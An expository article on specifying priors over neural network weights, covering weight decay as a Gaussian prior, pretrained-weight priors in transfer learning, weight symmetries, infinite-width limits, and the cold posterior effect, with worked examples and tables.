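# Priors over neural network weights: why they are hard to specify, and how pretrained parameters are used to set them

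## What a prior over network weights does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and the last layer produces the output, for example a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples, which gives a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights, so its predictions can reflect the uncertainty that remains after training on the examples. To build that distribution, the modeller starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights chosen before using the task's labelled data.

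Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* that Bayesian methods have long been criticised for depending on prior knowledge, and that this criticism applies especially to deep learning, where it is very hard to know before training which weights are plausible. Most practitioners fall back on a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred at zero. The main alternative is to centre the prior on the weights of a network already trained on another task. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses both. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. For the much larger ImageNet collection, the prior's mean is a set of pretrained weights and its standard deviation is 0.05.

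### Bayes' rule and weight decay

Write w for all the weights together and D for the training data, that is, the inputs and their labels. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the observed labels. For a classifier it is the product, over all the examples, of the probability given to the correct class. Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior p(w):

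p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior. A setting of the weights has high posterior density if it fits the labels well and is reasonably plausible under the prior. The denominator, called the evidence, is the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over all w. Dividing by it ensures that the posterior integrates to one.

The simplest use of the posterior is to look for its highest point, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

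−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w) + log p(D)

The last term does not depend on w, so it does not affect where the minimum lies. The first term on the right is the usual training loss. The MAP estimate therefore minimises the training loss plus a penalty, −log p(w), set by the prior. With a flat prior, the penalty is constant and the MAP estimate minimises the training loss alone.

Now let the prior be a zero-centred Gaussian with independent weights of variance σ². Its density is proportional to exp(−‖w‖² / 2σ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the quantity to minimise becomes

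training loss + ‖w‖² / 2σ²

The gradient of the penalty is w/σ². Each step of gradient descent with step size η therefore multiplies the weights by (1 − η/σ²) and also moves them down the gradient of the loss, which is why engineers call the penalty weight decay. Choosing a decay coefficient in effect chooses a prior variance. Software usually averages the loss over the n examples, so a penalty of (c/2)‖w‖² on the averaged loss corresponds to σ² = 1/(nc). With 50,000 images and c = 0.0001, the prior variance is 0.2.

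A Gaussian prior can be centred at any point w₀, not just zero. It then gives a penalty on the squared distance from w₀, which is called L2-SP when w₀ is the weights of a pretrained network.

### Averaging over weights

A MAP estimate is still a single network. The fuller Bayesian procedure predicts the label y of a new input x by averaging over all settings of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

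p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

To approximate the Bayesian model average, one draws weight vectors from the posterior (100 in the *probly* benchmark) and averages their predictions. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes ordinary training as the special case in which the posterior shrinks to one point. Using a single point loses little when the data determine the weights closely. But modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, and many different settings fit the data about equally well while disagreeing on new inputs. Averaging should help most in these cases.

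*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) treats this averaging, rather than the prior, as the defining feature of a Bayesian method. On that view, MAP estimation is penalised optimisation, however elaborate the prior. The distinction matters for experiments because a prior can affect results both by moving the minimum of the training objective and by changing how much each weight vector counts in the average. A prior that improves results in one of these ways may not improve them in the other.

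The exact posterior cannot be computed for any network of useful size, because the evidence is an integral over millions of dimensions with no closed form and the posterior has many separate peaks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) approximated it as closely as they could with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges on the true posterior if it runs for long enough. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They meant this approach as a scientific tool rather than a practical method. Sampling has since become faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report in *Position* that newer samplers, given a good starting point, take about as long as the initial training. Typical applications are still limited to networks with millions of weights.

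Most work on priors therefore relies on one of a few approximations. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior. The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian at the MAP estimate and sets its widths from the curvature of the loss there. Stochastic-gradient sampling adds calibrated noise to ordinary training steps, so that the weights keep moving through the plausible region and can supply samples. These methods can give noticeably different results. Izmailov and colleagues found that samplers that need little compute could predict well yet produce predictive distributions that differed from those of their reference method, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, gives the same warning. A disappointing result with a given prior may therefore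 be due to the approximation.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Many tasks have too few labelled examples to train a large network from scratch. A dermatology clinic, for example, may have only a few hundred diagnosed images of skin lesions. In transfer learning, the network is first trained on a larger source task, commonly ImageNet, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the target task, the task of interest. The two tasks usually have different classes, so the practitioner discards the last layer. The remaining layers, called the backbone, turn an image into a list of features. A new last layer, the head, turns those features into probabilities for the target classes.

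Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, write several common methods as a single model. With w now standing for the backbone's weights and V for the head's, the priors are

w ~ N(m, λS) and V ~ N(0, τI)

Here N(m, λS) is a Gaussian with mean m and covariance λS. The matrix S describes how much each weight varies around the mean and which weights tend to vary together, and λ scales S. The identity matrix I gives every weight the same variance and no correlation with the others. The head has no pretrained values, so its prior stays centred at zero.

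In standard fine-tuning, m is zero and S is the identity. The pretrained weights are only the starting point, and weight decay pulls the backbone away from them towards zero. A pretrained prior instead sets m to the pretrained weights and sometimes takes S from the source task as well. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) argues for this change on the principle that the starting point is not part of the training objective, so it would not affect the result of perfect optimisation unless several minima tied. The paper also observes that fine-tuned networks tend to stay in the region of the loss surface where they started, so initialisation already carries over a good deal of the source task. Experiments are needed to measure how much a prior adds to this.

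### One weight, three priors

A model with a single weight shows what is at stake. Suppose that the target data on their own suggest a value of 2.0, with variance 1. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², the posterior is a Gaussian too, one of the textbook cases that Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, list under conjugacy. Its mean is an average of m and 2.0, in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance:

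posterior mean = (m/s² + 2.0/1) / (1/s² + 1/1)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/1)

The standard prior N(0, 1) counts as much as the data, so the estimate is 1.0, halfway between the prior mean of 0 and the data's value of 2.0. A source task where the weight is near 1.6 might give the prior N(1.6, 0.25). That prior counts four times as much as the data, and the estimate is (6.4 + 2.0)/5 = 1.68. A misleading source task might give N(−1, 0.25), which is just as narrow but centered in the wrong place, and the estimate is (−4.0 + 2.0)/5 = −0.4. Since a Gaussian peaks at its mean, these are also the MAP estimates.

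Judging the methods requires assuming a true value, here 1.8. The last column of the table gives each method's squared error, averaged over many hypothetical target datasets of this size.

| Prior | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Average squared error if the right value is 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (data alone) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| N(0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| N(1.6, 0.25) | 1.68 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
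| N(−1, 0.25) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 5.06 |

The standard prior barely changes the error here. The well-placed prior cuts it by a factor of about fifteen, and the misplaced one multiplies it by five. Statisticians call this increase in error negative transfer. *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (Wycoff, Arab and Singh, 2025) describes it as a case where borrowing from a source is worse than using the target data alone.

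The variance column is more worrying, because both source priors lead to a posterior variance of 0.2. The formula for that variance contains neither the prior mean nor the observed value, so although the misleading prior's mean is three units from the observed value, the posterior variance is as small as if the two had agreed. More data would correct the estimate. With a hundred times as many target examples (variance 0.01, still centred on 2.0), the three priors give posterior means of 1.98, 1.98 and 1.88. Informative priors matter most when target data are scarce, which is also when there is least evidence to show that a prior is misleading.

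### Whether a prior learned from data is still a prior

The word suggests a belief that someone holds before seeing data, and a distribution distilled from a huge collection of photographs may look like cheating. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reply that every informative prior rests on data of some sort, and that learning one is sound so long as the labelled examples in the likelihood did not also go into the prior. Bayes' rule supports them. With D_S for the source data and D_T for the target data,

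p(w | D_S, D_T) ∝ p(D_T | w) p(w | D_S)

The posterior from the first dataset becomes the prior for the second. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the result is identical to pooling them and updating once. Source and target tasks differ, so the source posterior usually has to be widened to make a good prior, but using it as one is still valid.

Using the target labels both to set the prior and to update it can make the posterior too narrow. Suppose an analyst in the one-weight example chooses the prior N(2.0, 1) to match the target data, then updates on the same data. The posterior is N(2.0, 0.5), so its variance has halved although no new information has arrived. *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors* (2017) remarks that "using data twice" has no precise meaning, but this is the harm people generally have in mind. In *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi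 (2026) object that methods that estimate a prior from the data under analysis produce intervals that are too narrow, a complaint that goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley. They also present I. J. Good's more favorable view that such methods approximate a full analysis, which would put a further prior on the prior's own settings. The approximation is good when the data determine those settings precisely.

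Good's view is useful because pretrained priors, in practice, are not entirely independent of the target labels. Harvey and colleagues split the target examples four to one, chose λ, τ and the learning rate by the likelihood of the labels in the smaller part, and then refitted the model on all the examples. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also retrained on their validation images after tuning. Some labels therefore helped to set the width of the prior and then entered the likelihood. Because only a couple of numbers are chosen this way, there is little scope for self-confirmation, and accuracy on separate test images remains a fair measure. The choice can be unreliable, though, when there are few labels. The smallest CIFAR-10 experiment of Harvey and colleagues had ten labelled images, which left two for choosing the settings. Centring an ImageNet prior on weights trained on ImageNet labels would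 be a more serious breach, so the ImageNet prior in *probly* meets the condition only if its pretrained weights were trained on other data.

Target priors are commonly built around a single estimate from the source. *Bayesian Distance-to-Set Models* (2026) accepts this practice as valid but objects that it discards the uncertainty in the estimate, which can be large unless the source dataset is very large. Wycoff and colleagues make the same point about two-stage methods in general. Both works deal with linear models and modest source datasets, and pretraining on a very large dataset should reduce the problem. However much source data there is, though, the source weights may still not suit the target task, so the prior must be wide enough to allow for that too.

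## Why beliefs about a task do not translate into beliefs about weights

Before seeing a clinic's labelled photographs, a dermatologist already knows that most skin lesions are benign, that an irregular border is a bad sign, and that turning the camera does not change the diagnosis. This knowledge belongs in a prior, but none of it is about weights. To include it in a prior over weights, someone would have to work out which settings of several million weights give networks that behave as she expects.

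### A weight has no meaning on its own

Beliefs about a task are easier to turn into a prior over weights in linear regression than in a neural network. If a linear model predicts blood pressure from age, the coefficient is the change in blood pressure per year of age, and a doctor can give a plausible range for it. A weight in the third layer of a network, however, multiplies the output of a unit in the second layer. What that unit responds to depends on the weights before it, and the product's effect on the prediction depends on the weights after it. A weight of 0.3 can therefore help detect an irregular border in one network and do nothing useful in another. Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, wrote that a prior over weights "lacks any direct meaning" and that what matters is the prior over functions it implies. Much of the later work on these priors starts from that remark.

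Statisticians often obtain priors by interviewing experts, a process called elicitation. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) concludes that elicitation is not applicable here, since nobody has prior knowledge about the weights. A prior that expresses ignorance is also hard to write down. A flat prior has the same density everywhere, so it does not integrate to one over an unbounded space. The posterior usually still does in simple models, but Papamarkou and colleagues warn that it may not in a neural network. "Objective" priors such as the Jeffreys prior require the Fisher information matrix, which describes how precisely the data could determine each weight and each pair of weights. For ten million weights, this matrix has 10¹⁴ entries. Fortuin's review, *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), notes that such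 methods are often intractable at this size, so practitioners settle for a Gaussian that only seems uninformative.

### Many weight vectors, one function

Write relu(z) for the function that returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. It is the usual nonlinearity in modern networks. A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output computes

f(x) = a · relu(bx)

The network b·max(0, ax) outputs 6x for positive x and zero otherwise, both when a = 2 and b = 3 and when a = 0.5 and b = 12. Yet under independent N(0, 1) priors on a and b, the log densities of the two pairs, leaving out a shared constant, are −(4 + 9)/2 = −6.5 and −(0.25 + 144)/2 = −72.1. The prior density is therefore roughly 10²⁸ times as high at the first pair as at the second. No belief about the task could justify that ratio, because the two networks agree on every input.

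The density is highest when a and b both equal √6. More generally, among all pairs with positive b and slope ab = c, the smallest value of (a² + b²)/2 is |c|. Computing a MAP estimate under Gaussian priors on both weights therefore in effect penalises the absolute value of the slope. A Gaussian prior placed directly on the slope would have penalised its square, which punishes large slopes much more. The absolute-value penalty results from the network having two layers, and the modeller did not choose it.

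The same example shows how a flat prior can fail. The pairs (6/b, b) form a curve that extends to infinity, and the likelihood is constant along it. Under a flat prior, the region around such curves has infinite mass, however much data there is. In a hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, multiplying one unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Each unit can be rescaled independently, so the weight vectors that produce any given function form a family with at least 100 dimensions.

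Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 100 units therefore has 100! equivalent arrangements, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. When the nonlinearity is the hyperbolic tangent, flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit does not change the function either, which multiplies the count by 2¹⁰⁰.

The standard Gaussian prior assigns the same density to all these rearrangements, so they don't make it a worse statement of belief, but they do make sampling harder. Papamarkou and colleagues explain that the posterior has many equally high peaks that represent the same solution, and a sampler can get stuck at one or waste time moving between them. Constraining the weights can remove some of these duplicates and help the sampler. But in the experiments with ordinary training that they review, removing symmetries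 reduced the accuracy of small convolutional networks and made no difference to large ones.

The arbitrary ordering of hidden units is a bigger problem for an informative prior. Suppose that unit 1 responds to edges in one trained network and to red patches in another, while unit 40 does the reverse. Averaging the two networks weight by weight gives units that detect neither feature well, so the average would be a poor centre for a prior. A modeller can instead centre the prior on one of the networks. If that prior is narrow, it gives almost no probability to the other 100! − 1 arrangements of the same network. This is tolerable if training also starts from the chosen network, because the weights are then unlikely to move to another arrangement.

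### Width and depth change what a prior implies

Even if nobody can interpret an individual weight, one can draw complete weight vectors from the prior and look at the functions they produce. These functions depend heavily on the shape of the network. Suppose a network has one layer of 1,000 hidden ReLU units, every input and output weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input vector has length 1. Each hidden unit then receives a standard Gaussian value and passes on only the positive part, whose average square is 1/2. The output sums 1,000 such values, each multiplied by an output weight, so its variance is 1,000 × 1/2 = 500 and its standard deviation is about 22.

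Suppose a two-class classifier converts the output f to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). An output beyond ±4.6 gives one of the classes a probability above 99%. About 84% of networks drawn from this prior produce an output that extreme for a given input before any training. The share is about half with 100 hidden units and about 95% with 10,000, even though each weight has the same prior in all three cases.

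Dividing the variance of the output weights by the width fixes this. With 1,000 hidden units, the weight variance becomes 1/1,000 and the output has a standard deviation of 0.71, so typical probabilities lie between a third and two thirds. The same holds at any width. In deeper networks, each ReLU layer halves the variance again, so a weight variance of 2/width is better. The table gives the standard deviation of the output when every hidden layer has 1,000 units. The column headings refer to the weights in the later layers, and the first-layer weights always have variance 1.

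| Hidden layers | Variance 1 | Variance 1/width | Variance 2/width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | 11,000 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹³ | 0.03 | 1 |

An engineer who moves to a wider network and keeps the old weight-decay coefficient has therefore changed her prior over functions without meaning to.

Wilson and Izmailov reproduced this kind of saturation in a realistic network. They drew weights for a 20-layer residual network, a common design for images, from a Gaussian with variance 10. Each sampled network put most of the CIFAR-10 images in a single class, and that class varied from draw to draw.

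In a network with ReLU units, setting a separate variance for each layer, for instance to let early layers vary more than late ones, mostly does not express a richer belief about the function. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so (leaving aside the constant offsets called biases) raising the variance in one layer has the same effect on the function as raising it by the same factor in any other. Wilson and Izmailov warn that such layer-wise priors can combine to affect only the scale of the output. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) gives an exact formula in which the distribution of the output depends on the layer variances only through their product.

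### Millions of weights and their correlations

A Gaussian over ten million weights has about 5 × 10¹³ correlations, one for each pair. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 200 terabytes, and nobody has beliefs about any of them. The standard prior sets them all to zero, which is a strong assumption because independent uncertainties average out.

A prior can be vague about each weight yet fix their total size almost exactly. If ten million weights each have an independent N(0, 1) prior, the length of the weight vector is close to √10,000,000, or about 3,162, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Almost every draw has a length between 3,160 and 3,165. The density is highest at zero, where a MAP penalty pulls the weights, but practically no draws fall near zero. Fortuin objects that this thin spherical shell seldom reflects anything the modeller knows and can severely bias the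 inference. In a ReLU network, the overall length mainly governs the scale of the output, so a further prior on the scale would remove much of this false precision, but it would not specify which weights should vary together.

Nalisnick, Gordon and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Predictive Complexity Priors*, add that an unsuitable prior may go unnoticed even after an experiment, because the posterior approximation and a large dataset can weaken the prior's influence. They respond by stating preferences about predictions and converting them into a prior on the weights.

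### Infinitely wide networks

Neal found a case in which the map from weights to functions has a simple form. Take one hidden layer of n units with nonlinearity φ, and give the output weights vᵢ a variance of 1/n:

f(x) = v₁ φ(w₁·x) + … + vₙ φ(wₙ·x)

The terms are independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The same argument applies jointly to the outputs at any finite set of inputs. A random function whose values are jointly Gaussian in this way is called a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero, and everything else about it follows from its kernel, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs:

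k(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)]

The average is over the prior for a hidden unit's input weights w. Neal showed that the limit exists, and Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, gave the kernels for certain priors and nonlinearities.

For ReLU units with standard Gaussian input weights the average has a closed form. If two inputs have length 1 and the angle between them is θ,

k(x, x′) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π

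The two outputs have a correlation of 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.61 when they are 60 degrees apart, 0.32 at 90 degrees and 0 when they point in opposite directions. These correlations express a belief that an expert could dispute, that two photographs are likely to get similar predictions if their lists of pixel values point in similar directions. The dermatologist would object that a lesion moved to another corner of the frame is the same lesion, although its pixel list has changed completely.

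Neal used the limit to argue that suitably scaled priors remove the need to keep networks small, which many statisticians did to avoid overfitting. In his thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), he reported good results from large networks on small datasets. He also showed that the choice of nonlinearity and input-weight prior determines whether the limiting functions are smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion. Later work, which Fortuin reviews, extended the limit to deep networks, convolutional networks and networks with attention, the mechanism at the core of today's language models.

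The objection to the infinite-width limit is that the hidden layers cannot learn anything in it. The kernel depends on the architecture and the prior variances, and data does not change it. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, points out that pretraining an infinitely wide Bayesian network on ImageNet therefore cannot improve its features, because they are fixed before training starts.

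He demonstrated the loss on a network small enough to analyse, with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity, four inputs, ten outputs and 20 training examples. As the hidden layer widens, this network approaches plain linear regression. He generated data from small networks of the same type, then altered the inputs so that none of the models he compared was correct. Test performance rose with width up to a point and then declined. His measurements on a practical network are consistent with this result. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer's measure of similarity between images was close to the similarity of their labels and far from what the infinite limit predicts.

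Part of his analysis distinguishes MAP estimation from averaging over the posterior. In deep linear networks, the MAP estimate adapts its features to the labels at any width. In samples from the posterior, however, the prior increasingly dominates the features as the width grows, and the labels matter less. A very wide network can thus learn features under weight decay but not under full Bayesian inference with the same prior.

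Wilson and Izmailov share the worry about fixed kernels, as did the physicist David MacKay in the 1990s, but it applies to one way of taking the infinite-width limit. Fortuin describes theory in which only some layers become infinitely wide and the network can still learn features. Aitchison proposes inserting narrow layers to preserve this ability. Neal's argument also assumes that the weights in a layer share one distribution centred at zero. A prior centred on pretrained weights breaks that assumption, so networks drawn from it can start with learned features.

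### Networks of finite width

Real networks are larger than the two-weight example but still finite, and their outputs under a Gaussian weight prior are not Gaussian. The two-weight example shows why. Its slope is a product of two Gaussian variables, and such products take extreme values more often than a single Gaussian variable does. A standard Gaussian variable falls more than five standard deviations from zero about once in 1.7 million draws, while the product of two such variables does so about once in 460.

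Each layer adds another factor to the product. Vladimirova and colleagues proved a theorem, summarised by Chang (2021) in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, that the values of individual units are Gaussian in the first layer. In the second, their tails fall off roughly like e^(−r) at distance r from zero, where a Gaussian's would fall off like e^(−r²), and the bound on the tails weakens further in deeper layers. Noci and colleagues, and separately Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, then derived exact densities for networks of finite width. Starting from the formula for ReLU networks, Coulson and Wells bound the tails for a network with d layers of weights by e^(−κr^(2/d)), where κ is a constant. Depth, which engineers choose for other reasons, therefore affects how plausible the prior makes extreme outputs.

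Coulson and Wells also rewrite the exact density in a form that is easier to understand. Once the values of the last hidden layer are fixed, the output is Gaussian with some variance v. Those values are random, so v is too, and the output's distribution is a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians. With one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, v varies by about 7% around its mean, so Neal's limit describes the output well. With ten such layers, v varies by about 23%, and with ten layers of 100 units, by nearly 80%.

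The same randomness makes feature learning possible. In a finite network, the hidden layers define a kernel that varies from one draw of the weights to the next, so the data can make some kernels more probable than others. For deep linear networks, Aitchison calculated that the variance of the kernel under the prior is proportional to depth divided by width, and he confirmed this with 10,000 sampled networks. Narrow, deep networks thus have both the heaviest tails and the most freedom to adapt their features. The 1/width rule fixes the scale of the outputs, but it does not determine how heavy the tails are or how freely the features can adapt.

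Whether the tails do any harm depends on the problem. Coulson and Wells study the classical problem of estimating several true values from one observation of each, where the noise has variance 1. They use the outputs of a ReLU network at a single fixed input as the prior for those values. Reporting the observations unchanged gives an average total squared error equal to the number of values, and no estimator has a lower worst-case error. With fixed weight variances, the estimator based on the network prior has a higher worst-case error. The prior's tails are heavier than a Gaussian's but still too light, so the estimates of large values are pulled too far towards zero. Adding a suitable prior on the output variance reduces the worst-case error to the lowest possible level when there are at least five values. Because the study uses only one input, its result concerns the scale of the outputs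 and not how predictions for different images should be related.

### The case for a vague prior and a good architecture

Wilson and Izmailov accept these objections to stating beliefs weight by weight but deny that they are much of a problem. They argue that a prior over weights has no meaning in isolation and affects predictions only in combination with the architecture. Researchers have spent decades building knowledge into architectures, so a vague Gaussian over the weights of a good one may already be a sensible prior over functions, even if nobody can work out that prior by inspecting the weights.

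They distinguish a model's support, which is the range of datasets it could produce, from its inductive bias, which is how it spreads probability over that range. They want the support to be as large as possible and the inductive bias to favour the kind of data that occur in practice. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will generalise. On this view, a polynomial with 10,000 terms is a reasonable model of monthly airline passenger numbers, provided the prior on its coefficients gives most of the probability to simple curves.

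A convolutional architecture can encode a belief about a task. As Arbel and colleagues explain, a convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the whole image and so applies the same filter everywhere. In terms of priors, the copies of a weight at different positions are perfectly correlated. The dermatologist can therefore build in, at least approximately, her belief that a lesion's position in the frame does not matter, without specifying a value for any weight. Convolution also fixes an enormous number of correlations that nobody could have specified one by one.

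Wilson and Izmailov bring several pieces of evidence that such priors are useful before any training:

- A simple classifier that compares CIFAR-10 images by their raw pixels has a test accuracy of 54%. When the images first pass through a convolutional network with random weights, it rises to 71%. Adding weight decay gains only another two points.
- Untrained convolutional networks can remove noise from a photograph or fill in missing parts without having learned from any other photograph.
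- In a small convolutional network with weights drawn from the prior, the outputs for two handwritten images of the same digit are more strongly correlated than the outputs for two different digits. This held at every prior variance they tried.
- As they replaced more of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the approximate evidence for a residual network fell. The network can fit random labels perfectly, but its prior gives them less probability than the real ones.

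They also attribute the saturated classifiers' strong preference for one class to a badly chosen overall variance, which can be set better with validation data or the usual weight-decay setting. With a prior standard deviation of 0.24, sampled networks spread their predictions over the classes. Even with the bad value, the average over many sampled networks was reasonable, and individual posterior samples corrected their scale quickly as labelled examples were added. They consider the correlations between images more important, because these still influence predictions when the dataset is very large, and they come mostly from the architecture. They therefore advise caution about forcing networks to imitate familiar Gaussian processes, since networks are useful precisely because their biases are different.

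Some of the correlation in the third experiment would appear with almost any sensible measure of similarity, because handwritten copies of the same digit resemble one another pixel by pixel. The rise from 54% to 71% is more convincing because it is a comparison with the raw-pixel classifier. However, trained convolutional networks exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the difference has to come from features learned from labels. All four experiments use images, the kind of data for which convolution was designed.

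Fortuin is less satisfied with the default. He notes that artificially sharpened, or "cold", posteriors often predict better and takes this as a sign that standard priors are wrong, an interpretation that Wilson and Izmailov dispute. He also argues that each task may have its own best prior, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method is best on every dataset. Chang, however, reports that preliminary studies on small networks found no conclusive evidence against Gaussian priors.

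Much of this disagreement is about how much a prior should do. Wilson and Izmailov make a strong case that the default is a reasonable prior for images in general, and they allow that it could be improved. But the default is the same for every task that uses the same architecture, so a network for skin lesions and a network for handwritten digits have the same prior, apart from the number of classes. A dataset of 50,000 labelled images can make up for what the prior leaves out, but 200 photographs of lesions may not, and no standard layer encodes the dermatologist's knowledge that an irregular border is a bad sign.

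## What the standard Gaussian prior costs in practice

A prior that omits expert knowledge does little harm if the data can make up for it. The best-known evidence that the standard Gaussian prior does real harm comes from experiments in which the full Bayesian average predicted worse than a single trained network.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from the posteriors of two ordinary networks with an N(0, 1) prior on every weight. One was a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, and the other sorted film reviews from the IMDB website into positive and negative. In both cases the average over the samples did worse than one network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method. They then raised the posterior density to a power:

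p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

T is called the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a value below 1 gives a narrower, "cold" one. In the one-weight example with the standard prior, lowering T to 0.1 changes the posterior from N(1.0, 0.5) to N(1.0, 0.05). The peak, and therefore the MAP estimate, stays the same, but the average is taken over a narrower range of weights. Setting T to 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and dividing the prior variance by ten.

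On CIFAR-10, accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) both improved markedly once the temperature T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average beat both the ordinary posterior and the single SGD network. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at low temperatures, called the cold posterior effect, is troubling because T = 1 gives the best predictions on average if the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact. At least one of the three must therefore be wrong. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cooled posteriors, in one case because of a coding mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

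They first checked the computation. On small networks with synthetic data generated from the prior, where T = 1 must be best on average, their sampler closely matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and T = 1 performed best. Changing the batch size made little difference.

Wenzel and colleagues tested the prior by drawing weights from it for the residual network and averaging each network's predictions over the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network gave most of its probability to the same few classes whatever the image. Averaged over 100 draws, the class probabilities were nearly equal, so the prior does not favour any class, but a typical network drawn from it almost ignores its input. Wilson and Izmailov attributed this kind of behaviour to a badly chosen variance. However, Wenzel and colleagues had already tried variances from 0.001 to 10, and the best temperature was well below 1 for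 all of them.

Two further experiments gave less clear results. In fully connected networks, where each unit receives every output of the previous layer, the effect grew with depth and width, as expected if the prior were the cause. A bad prior should also hurt performance most when there are few examples. With less film-review data, the Bayesian average deteriorated faster than a MAP estimate under the same prior, but on CIFAR-10 it deteriorated more slowly.

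### Priors modelled on trained weights

Even if nobody can state a belief about weights, researchers can examine the weights that training produces. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained several networks by SGD with a flat prior, so that weight decay would not affect the trained weights.

In a fully connected network and a small convolutional one, both trained on MNIST handwritten digits, extreme weights were more common than under a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially with distance from zero, fitted the tails reasonably well. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the weights had somewhat heavy tails in the early layers and were nearly Gaussian in the later ones. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that early filters respond to small patches of the image, which requires a few large weights and many close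 to zero.

The convolutional networks also had correlated weights. In a 3 × 3 filter, which has nine weights for each input channel, weights at neighbouring positions tended to have similar values. Weights further apart were less correlated, or negatively correlated in the first layer of the digit network. Positions in a filter, unlike positions in the order of hidden units, mean the same thing in every network, so one can average this pattern over filters and training runs. Fortuin and colleagues found no such pattern between channels, but their method could not have detected one inside the network, because the order of the channels there is arbitrary.

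To capture the heavy tails, they used independent Laplace and Student-t priors. For the filters, they used a Gaussian prior in which the covariance between two weights of the same filter is exp(−d), where d is the distance between their positions. Adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.37, weights two positions apart 0.14, and opposite corners 0.06. The table compares these priors with the standard Gaussian.

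| Network and task | Prior | Error and NLL | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and clothing images | Laplace, Student-t | Considerably better at T = 1 | Disappears or reverses |
| Convolutional, digits and clothing images | Laplace, Student-t | Similar at T = 1, worse when cold | Disappears |
| Convolutional, digits and clothing images | Correlated Gaussian | Slightly better | About the same |
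| Residual, CIFAR-10 | Correlated Gaussian | Slightly better at T = 1, clearly better when cold | Stronger |

The second row shows why removing the cold posterior effect is a poor test of a prior. In the convolutional networks, heavy tails removed the effect by making the cold posteriors worse, while predictions at T = 1 hardly changed. In the residual network, the better prior strengthened the effect. Better predictions also did not always come with better uncertainty estimates. With heavy tails in the fully connected network, predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies less well on rotated digits but better on clothing.

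The Gaussian prior had the lowest median error on three of nine small regression tasks, the Laplace on two and the Student-t on four. The samplers had not converged well on these tasks, so the rankings are weak evidence.

Fortuin and colleagues used trained weights indirectly, taking only the general shape of a distribution from them, whereas a pretrained prior uses the weight values themselves. Some information from the digit labels was used twice, in the prior and in the likelihood, but it affected the prior only through the choice between a few families of distributions.

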